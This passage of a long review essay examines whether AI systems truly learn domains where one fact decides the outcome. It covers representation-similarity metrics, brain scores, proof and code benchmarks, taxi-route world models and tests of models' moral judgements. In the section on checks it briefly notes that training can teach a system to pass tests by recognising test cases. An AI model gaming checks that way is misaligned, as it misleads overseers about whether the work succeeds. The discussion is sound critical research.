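
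The trend in neighbour overlap is not fully secure either. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for BLOOMZ at middle depth, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap fell from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but a conclusion about reality should not depend so heavily on how researchers treat outliers.

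### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also tended to grow with model size, even after the correction for chance. The paper concludes that networks converge on global structure too.

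However, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by an image model's tree and a language model's tree. The tree therefore mostly repeats the local measure and provides little independent evidence of global agreement.

You et al. also tested what happens when distances have to match. They gave each shared neighbour a weight of exp(−|log *r*|/*τ*), where *r* is the ratio of its distance in one network to its distance in the other, after putting both networks on a common scale. With *τ* = 0.1, a mismatch of about 10% reduces the weight to 0.37, and the overall score fell to 39% of its original value. With *τ* = 0.01, a mismatch of 1% has the same effect on the weight, and the score fell to less than 6% of its original value. The rise in the score with model size also flattened,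 which is more important than the lower scores because a stricter test always lowers the score.

In 136 real pairs of image and language models, most of the mismatch was about which items are closer together. The mismatch would be harmless if two networks agreed on the order of all the distances and only stretched them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in an idealized model when two learners have different training objectives, but they found almost none of it in the real pairs. Allowing any stretch that preserves the order explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a linear rescaling did.

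The number of test items also affects neighbour overlap. On one collection of photographs, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 items to 0.0085 with 16,384. Koepke and co-authors reported a similar fall in *Back into Plato's Cave* and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the test becoming harder, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much more similar to it when there are more candidates.

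Both views have some support. As the number of items grew, the chance level fell even faster than the overlap, so agreement rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. The models must therefore share some fine structure. But an overlap of 0.0085 means that ten photographs have, on average, less than one shared neighbour between them. For copies of one small language model that differed only in their random starting weights, the overlap hardly changed with the number of items.

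### Untrained networks and unsolved problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models with each other on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It mainly tested 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated some tests on two models with 70 and 72 billion. Untrained copies of the 14 models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

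Untrained networks know nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design and from the test problems. For example, two problems that share many words may produce similar activations in any network of this type. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same concepts. This objection applies less to the comparison of photographs with captions, because the two models receive completely different inputs. The result also does not show that training generally makes models' concepts less similar, since training may replace crude similarities with finer distinctions, only some of which the models share.

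Usama and Chang also divided the problems by difficulty, and found that average CKA was higher on hard problems. It was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Plain CKA, which they used, has a high chance level with so few problems, but neighbour overlap, whose chance level is only about 0.02, showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584). The pattern also held for the two largest models. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this only after seeing the result.

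They also looked at where in the network the similarity occurs. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and split its layers at the point where the probes first succeeded. CKA similarity between the models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models seem to represent a problem similarly at first and then process it differently.

Finally, Usama and Chang tested whether models share a representation of whether an answer is correct. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy. Removing the activity the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but barely use it. The evidence for sharing is thin, however, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63% of the time.

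### Comparing language models with brains

To compare a language model with people, researchers usually use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, to record volunteers' brain activity while they read or listen to a story. The researchers then give the model the same story and fit a linear map from its activations to the signal at each point in the brain. The correlation between the predicted and measured signals is called the brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 functional MRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used this method.

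Most of the reviewed evidence suggests that larger and better models predict brain activity more accurately. Antonello and co-authors found that this accuracy grows with the logarithm of model size. The middle layers usually do better than the final ones, which specialize in predicting the next word. Merlin and Toneva found that some of the match between models and brains remains after accounting for information about individual words and for how well the model predicts text. Better text prediction is also not always necessary for a close match. Hosseini and co-authors found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

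But a larger model also gives the linear map more activations to predict from. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design, and counting only the brain activity that the untrained ones could not predict. Larger models then did no better, and the contribution of training may even have shrunk with size. Gröger and colleagues found the same difficulty in comparisons between networks, and it weakens the claim that models become more brain-like as they grow. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence favours the Platonic hypothesis overall, though not uniformly.

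A high brain score, like a high probe score, does not show that the model uses the information, or that the model and the brain divide the world in the same way. Brain scans also miss much of what the brain represents. In a study closer to human values, Meek and co-authors trained models further on moral reasoning or directly on brain recordings. Neither kind of training consistently improved the match with people's brain activity.

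### Rare cases and shared errors

Even a very high similarity score would provide little assurance in a fragile domain, because the score is an average over ordinary items. A test with 1,024 items would probably miss an error as rare as the one in the earlier example of a learned score. Even if the test included one such item, and two networks disagreed completely about that item's neighbours while agreeing on everything else, their overlap would only fall from 1 to about 0.997, which is too small a drop for anyone to notice.

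Neighbour overlap is also a poor measure of whether two networks have learned the differences between neighbouring items. For example, two descriptions of a medical procedure may be nearest neighbours in both networks because they share nearly all their words, even though the patient consented in only one. The overlap would be the same whether both networks had learned this distinction or neither had.

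Two networks can also agree because they share a mistake. If the medical literature has overlooked a deadly interaction between two drugs, networks trained on it will probably both treat the combination as safe. Similarity tracked accuracy poorly in Usama and Chang's results, where the average CKA between pairs of models was 0.959 when both were wrong and 0.897 when both were right. Comparing an AI with people has the same problem, since people make mistakes too and may have passed them on through the training data.

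Low similarity is not evidence that a concept is missing. Similarity measures combine everything a network represents about the test items, and a concept such as harm may be only a small part of that. Two networks could both have an accurate, simple embedding of harm and still score low overall because they represent grammar, style and subject matter differently.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for tests based on what a system does with its representations. In a fragile domain, researchers could test pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the patient consented. They would check whether each network represents the two cases differently, then intervene on that difference to see whether it affects the network's decision.

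## Technical design: learning where small errors are fatal

Software, mathematics and engineering are good tests of whether AI systems can learn domains where a single fact can decide the outcome, because people can usually check whether a result works. One wrong character can stop a program from running, and one false step makes a proof invalid.

### How errors compound, and what a check changes

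Suppose a design has 200 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the design correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1% per step, raises that chance to about 82%. For a design with 2,000 steps, the same lower error rate gives only about a 14% chance.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a misunderstanding spoils every step of one design in a hundred and the other designs are perfect, the average reliability per step is 99%, and 99% of the designs work. So the average alone doesn't determine how often a long design succeeds.

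Checking can matter even more. Suppose a checker examines each step, catches 90% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, and the system retries each rejected step. Then about one in 1,000 accepted steps is wrong, and the 99% system completes the design 82% of the time, although it has learned nothing more about the domain.

With a perfect checker, even a very weak system can succeed. If only 1% of a system's attempted proofs are valid, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 300 attempts, and the checker will find it. A solved problem is therefore weak evidence of how well a system understands mathematics unless one also knows how many attempts it took.

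### The record in mathematics and software

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because between them Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

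Those problems have known answers, but AI systems have also begun to solve open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by its Astra model. It quotes Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI also failed on other major problems and has not disclosed how many, or how much human guidance Astra received.

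*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems in advance. Bloom maintains a website of Erdős problems, 652 of which were open in August 2026. From these he picked 68 conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can consult an offline library of 476,000 papers but has no internet access. Five systems took the test, and Astra scored 3% (2 of 68).

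According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The difference between 2 and 17 suggests that budgets and repeated attempts matter a lot, though the 17 include any solutions found without AI.

All the proofs in this test are in Lean, a language that allows software to check every step. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing library and generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed those 18. The checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the given statement, since otherwise a system could pass by proving something easier.

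*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, his toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. If any wrong line had been fatal, he would have needed to make no more than about one error per 770,000 lines for an even chance of success. Programmers make errors far more often than that, and they succeed by finding and fixing them.

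A rewrite like this is an unusually favourable case because the old program shows what the new one should do, and Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's compiler lets through. Humans also supervised the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner as saying that he spent about three hours planning with Claude before coding began, and that a small team would have needed a full year for the rewrite. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is an interested party.

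Checks can be wrong. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so models scored lower than they should have. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores.

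Physical engineering is harder to check than mathematics or software. A simulator can quickly show that a bridge would collapse under its intended load, but it is a model and will miss any danger left out of it. A prototype doesn't have this weakness, but it takes time and money to build, and each test to destruction uses one up. A strong record in mathematics and software therefore does not by itself show a comparable ability to design things that have to work in the physical world.

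### Good directions without a good map

A system can also perform well without an accurate model of its domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Their taxi records gave only the start and end of each ride, so they generated the turns in between. One network learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy" shortest paths), and a third from random walks. Each network learned to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far, without seeing a map.

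Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But legal moves are weak evidence of a good model, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

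They therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the third network's directions, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. They also added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, and the map reconstructed from these was much more accurate. They concluded that the network was not just making occasional mistakes with a correct map.

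The networks trained on shortest paths also handled detours badly. The test sometimes replaced a turn with the legal turn that the network rated least likely. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, so about a third of the test routes probably contained a detour. This suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

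In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. To test whether the network used this information, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection from the activations and added the direction for one next to the destination. In 200 such tests, the network made the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections instead.

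They attribute the illegal turns to overlap between these directions. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections, but most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. If the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's signal can become the strongest. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. It becomes a problem mainly when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 5.4% of those in one test, but only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides.

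Strengthening the signal for the correct position reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on rides with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test and found that the network had located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The original conclusion was therefore wrong for this network, which has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it.

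The other two networks are different. The first two columns of figures below come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour per turn | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection recovered after a legal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
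| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Without detours, the three networks perform almost identically, yet only the one trained on random walks has a good map. A probe by Vafa and colleagues did locate the taxi in 91% of examples even for the shortest-path network, but it may have done poorly at intersections that rides seldom visit. The lack of a good map in the other two networks does not contradict the theorems on world models, which apply only to agents that succeed at a very wide range of goals.

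The kind of data probably mattered more than the amount. The noisy set had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-path set, but its network did no better. The random-walk set was three times as large as the noisy set, so its size may also have helped. Random walks include streets that sensible drivers would avoid, so a network has to learn those streets to predict the next turn.

Vafa and colleagues also ran their continuation test on large language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. That model is now very old, and the taxi network shows that a low score on this kind of test can have causes other than a bad internal model.

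### Which distinctions a network keeps

The planetary network described earlier, which predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not yield Newton's law, raises the same problem of interpretation. To find out what the network would rely on when it learned something new, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of it on 100 small datasets, in which each answer was a simple function of the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that represented orbits in those terms should give similar answers for similar physical states. But the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

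Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to dividing the coordinates into bins. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise to reliably calculate distances or the force that depends on them. In smaller experiments, they found that the error in the learned coordinates (1 − R²) grew with the number of bins *V* and shrank with the amount of training data *D*, roughly as 0.52*V*^1.33/*D*^1.15. By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for the same accuracy. An awkward input format can therefore keep a network from learning a domain it could otherwise learn.

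Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the path of a planet and ten values of the gravitational force on it, then asked it to fill in the remaining values without telling it that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

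Their results with Othello suggest a more general reason why a network can predict well without having a good model. They took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. When the networks learned new tasks, they were also more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish such boards, except where the difference affects later moves.

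Training on moves still taught these networks a great deal about the board. On one new task, saying which player had more discs, a network of the type used in language models reached 96% accuracy after earlier training on moves, compared with 75% without it. So the networks had learned more than a list of legal moves, but what they had learned reflected what was useful for predicting those moves.

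### One skill in several pieces

A network can also get every answer right and still miss the structure behind the answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained the second to copy the first one's picture.

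The two networks are very different inside. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers, and changing one of its weights can alter the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any weight produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call its representations *fractured*, because one regularity is split into disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that should be separate affect each other. To check whether the trained network had the same orderly features in a less obvious form, they analysed the activations and varied the weights in other ways, and found the same contrast.

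They worry that large models have the same defect, and that it will show up where training data is sparse. Their example is GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. It correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three. If it had used a single method of addition, it would have given the same total for both.

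But the skull is weak evidence about large models. The trained network had to learn only one picture, and its training data included every pixel, so representing symmetry would not have helped it. Using one method for all objects does help a model with limited capacity that has to add many kinds of them. Visitors to Picbreeder also kept choosing among variations on earlier pictures, which probably favoured networks in which small changes had sensible effects. Kumar and colleagues accept that failures like GPT-3's are harder to find in newer models, but argue that good behaviour may conceal the fracture. If so, researchers will have to look inside the models to settle the question.

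*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests a related idea on a language model with 7 billion parameters. If a model had one store of facts that it used in the same way for every task, the log-probability of a correct answer would be the sum of a number for the fact and a number for the task. Some facts and some tasks would be harder than others, but no fact would be unusually easy in one task and unusually hard in another. The test rejected this pattern at every stage of training. The interaction between fact and task grew during training, and in the final model it explained 23% of the variation.

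Fractured knowledge would explain this result, but the result doesn't establish that the model stores the same fact more than once. A model that stored each fact once would produce the same result if it retrieved certain facts less reliably in some tasks. The taxi network had that kind of problem, since its map was accurate but the network could not always use it.

### What checks contribute, and where they are missing

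Compilers, proof checkers and experiments filter out mistakes when a system is in use, which can make an unreliable system useful without improving its model of the domain. They can also improve that model during training. Developers can have the system write many programs or proofs and reward the ones that pass, which corrects errors that its original training data would never have exposed. The system then learns about its own typical mistakes as well as the polished work that people publish.

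But training of this kind teaches only what the check measures. If a program can pass tests by recognising the test cases, a system may learn to write such programs. Optimizing a learned score creates the same problem. Lean's checker is much harder to fool than a typical set of software tests, but it does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

The technical record is good evidence that a domain can be learned even when it is very detailed and sensitive to small errors, as a research-level proof or half a million lines of code is. It is much weaker evidence about domains where errors stay hidden. An AI that advises on a merger or a prison sentence may never get feedback on what would have happened under a different decision. Data about what people do can correct some errors, but no comparable test exists for what they would want after long reflection. A check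 that corrects a system's beliefs also may not correct its aims.

Training a model to predict text checks its guess against every word. Text about human life contains an enormous amount of information about what people care about. But this text may resemble the taxi network's shortest paths more than its random walks, because people mostly write about situations that have happened or are easy to imagine. A model could predict such text very well and still have a poor understanding of the situations the text leaves out.

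The obvious remedy is to collect judgements about strange and varied cases, just as the random walks covered streets that ordinary routes avoid. This is harder than generating the Manhattan data, because somebody must first work out the right answer to each unfamiliar moral question. A computer generated the 91 million random walks and could guarantee that every turn was legal.

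## How well AI systems predict human behaviour and moral judgement

Even when a moral question has no agreed answer, researchers can record how people answer it and check whether a model predicts their answers. They can do the same for people's beliefs, their choices and what changes their minds. Most of these tests cover only familiar cases. A few alter a familiar case slightly so that it means something different, which begins to test accuracy out of distribution.

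### Beliefs and choices

In a standard test of reasoning about beliefs, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She will expect chocolate, because she hasn't seen inside. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Kosinski found language models did about as well as children on such tests, and suggested in 2024 that the models might be able to reason about other minds. But Hu and co-authors showed in 2025 that small changes to the stories led to absurd answers. For example, when a story made the container transparent, the models' answers didn't take that into account.

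The original stories appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model can answer questions about them correctly by following the usual pattern. Making the container transparent changes only a few words but reverses the correct answer. Newer models have replaced the ones tested in these studies, so the results don't show how current systems would do.

Early attempts to predict the outcomes of experiments also had mixed results. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the materials from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. The model reproduced the original result in three of the eight studies they could analyse. Later work was more favourable. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, describe a comparison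 across 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions and often exaggerated effect sizes.

A main effect is the average result of changing one thing, while an interaction means that the result depends on something else. An apology usually calms an angry customer, but a fifth apology for the same fault may make her angrier. In a fragile domain, the decisive fact is often one that changes the effect of another in this way, so weakness at predicting interactions is worrying even when a model predicts average effects well.

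In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict what people do in experiments. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur but accepts that it does remarkably well on its developers' benchmark.

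Much of the criticism is about whether Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is only a model of behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. Bowers and co-authors add that Centaur lacks the limits of human cognition, that nobody knows how to extract a theory from it, and that its developers had not given it difficult tests.

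The complaint about testing matters most for judging what an AI has learned. A model can predict people well without an explicit mechanism, and fitting other data too does not erase what it has learned about people. Neither point settles whether its predictions hold up in unfamiliar cases.

### A high correlation can hide reversed verdicts

In 2023, Dillion and co-authors compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Even a correlation this high is compatible with some very large errors. Suppose people rate half the scenarios +3 and the other half −3, and a model gives the same ratings except in *k* scenarios, split evenly between the two halves, where it gives the opposite rating. The correlation is then 1 − 2*k*/464, which is about 0.95 when *k* = 12. A model could therefore reverse a dozen verdicts and still match the published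 figure. This is an illustration, and GPT-3.5's actual errors may all have been small.

Schröder and colleagues looked for such reversals by changing a few words in 30 of the scenarios. One of the originals is about a person who worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. The new version replaces "wrongfully" with "rightfully", which should turn a good deed into a doubtful one. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models for ratings ten times each. The table shows average ratings for the prisoners and three other scenarios:

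| Change in the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| *Taking a shortcut* → *running* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its *owner* → its *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
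| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell by nearly four points, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 0.05. People disagreed widely about the new version (standard deviation 2.93), but with nearly 190 raters, their average is still clearly below zero. In the marathon example, the model gave running in the race as bad a rating as cheating.

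The results for all 30 scenarios are as follows:

| Rater | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All four models appear to predict people's judgements almost perfectly on the original scenarios. The ratings of the two models with the highest correlations changed most after the rewording. Centaur did no better than the model it was built from, so training on millions of additional human responses did not help with these cases.

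Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because a model trained on text generalizes to similar strings of words, not necessarily to similar meanings. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and co-authors that no feasible method can produce, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. But the proof does not show how common the failures are or whether they matter, and people don't predict each other perfectly either.

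The argument about strings of words also seems too strong as a general claim. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as much as people's, and even GPT-4o-mini's rating of the traps rose by more than two points. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that errors with negations and opposites have become less frequent in larger models, and all four models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the rewordings also look like typing errors (in one, a man cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him), although people and models were told that strange wording was deliberate. A model that gives a wrong rating may also have learned the distinction but failed to apply it, as the taxi network sometimes failed to use an accurate map. Still, the experiment shows that a model whose ratings correlate at 0.99 with people's on familiar scenarios can miss the one word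 that decides a case.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Other changes alter how strongly people feel about an act without necessarily reversing their verdict. Someone who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for her own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote 302 dilemmas to stress the good consequences of breaking a rule, to describe the victim's suffering vividly, or to make the victim a relative or friend. They asked 22 models about every scenario 60 times each, varying the question format and answer order. Nearly all models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

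People also became more willing, but for different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness to the victim had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). For most of the models, consequences had the largest effect. Sauter and Schirmer found that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its answers changed in the same cases as theirs.

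That last finding is less certain than it looks. If the survey divided people evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 saw each version, and the measured shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of up to about 12 points, which is as large as the shifts themselves. Even a model that predicted people's true shifts perfectly would match the measured ones only loosely.

Wu and Dreher found a clearer difference by asking about motives as well as verdicts. In their scenario, a physician knows about fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people (125 and 742) and five models used six-point scales to rate the physician's moral character and how far each of four motives had driven the decision: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility.

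The models mostly reproduced people's ranking of the physician's character, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in the smaller group's version of the scenario. These correlations are based on only four averages, one for each decision, so they can be high even when a model barely distinguishes between two of the decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

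The models differed more from people in how they rated the physician's motives. People in the smaller group rated his desire to help others about the same whether he reported the fraud or stayed silent (a change of −0.01 points), while all five models rated it higher when he reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated him 0.66 points more hostile when he reported it. The models' hostility ratings changed less, rising for some and falling for others.

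This matters when motive decides the case. Among people, each additional point of perceived hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, so the difference between the bottom and the top of the scale was worth about 0.7 points. In four of the five models the link was weaker, and worth at most about 0.35 points. A model like this could agree with people about a typical whistleblower and then be too generous to one who reports a rival out of spite. (The models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which can weaken such a link artificially, and the study did not test a spiteful whistleblower directly.)

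### Survey answers and the range of human values

An average can also hide how much people differ from one another. Wu and Dreher cite a benchmark covering 15 models and seven major social surveys, which found that the models' answers varied less than people's and tracked changes over time poorly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, using 106 models and about 95,000 people interviewed for the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored both models and people on ten basic values, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence.

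The models did not reproduce the range of human answers. Most models' answers differed more from those of the country they most resembled than any two countries' answers differed from each other. Of the 21 models the paper examines most closely, 11 gave less varied answers than the population of any country. The leading models mostly gave answers closest to those of a group that values stimulation, power and independence highly and makes up only about a tenth of respondents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards answers people find agreeable.

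However, comparing a single model with a national average exaggerates how unusual the model is, because most individuals also differ from their country's average. By the paper's measure, six of the 22 models in its main table, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are closer to the worldwide average than the centre of that human group is.

A more basic limitation is that the study mostly measures the values models express, not what they know about other people's values. A model that answers every question like an adventurous liberal may still predict correctly how a conservative farmer would answer. To test this, researchers would have to ask each model to predict how particular groups or individuals would answer, then score its predictions. The result does count against using a model's own answers as a sample of human opinion. It would also be a serious problem if developers treated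 those answers as a statement of what people want.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Asking for a definition is the simplest way to test whether a model knows a psychological concept, but it works better for people than for models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It treats an understanding of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a few questions such that nobody with a wrong function would answer all of them correctly. But a model may misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, so it can answer those questions correctly and still misclassify other examples. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

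"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of it. They were also wrong a little over a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

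The psychological concepts were biases, such as the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice about oneself. The models were fairly good at making up examples of a bias, with failure rates between 0 and 27%. They were much worse at recognizing biases in 40 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, with error rates from about 31% for the best models to about 41% for the worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not fail any of the writing or editing tasks about biases, but it was wrong on about 31% of the posts.

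Part of this gap may come from the answer key, which was the majority opinion of three psychologists who read each post. Whether an anxious boyfriend is being cynical or sensible is sometimes a matter of opinion, so a model that disagrees with the majority has not necessarily misunderstood the concept. The models tested were also the leading ones of 2024 and early 2025. Still, the contrast between made-up examples and real posts is a reason to distrust tests that use tidy textbook cases. A made-up example usually contains only the facts that matter, while a person's own account of a quarrel omits some of them and includes many irrelevant ones.

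### Persuading people without knowing what is good for them

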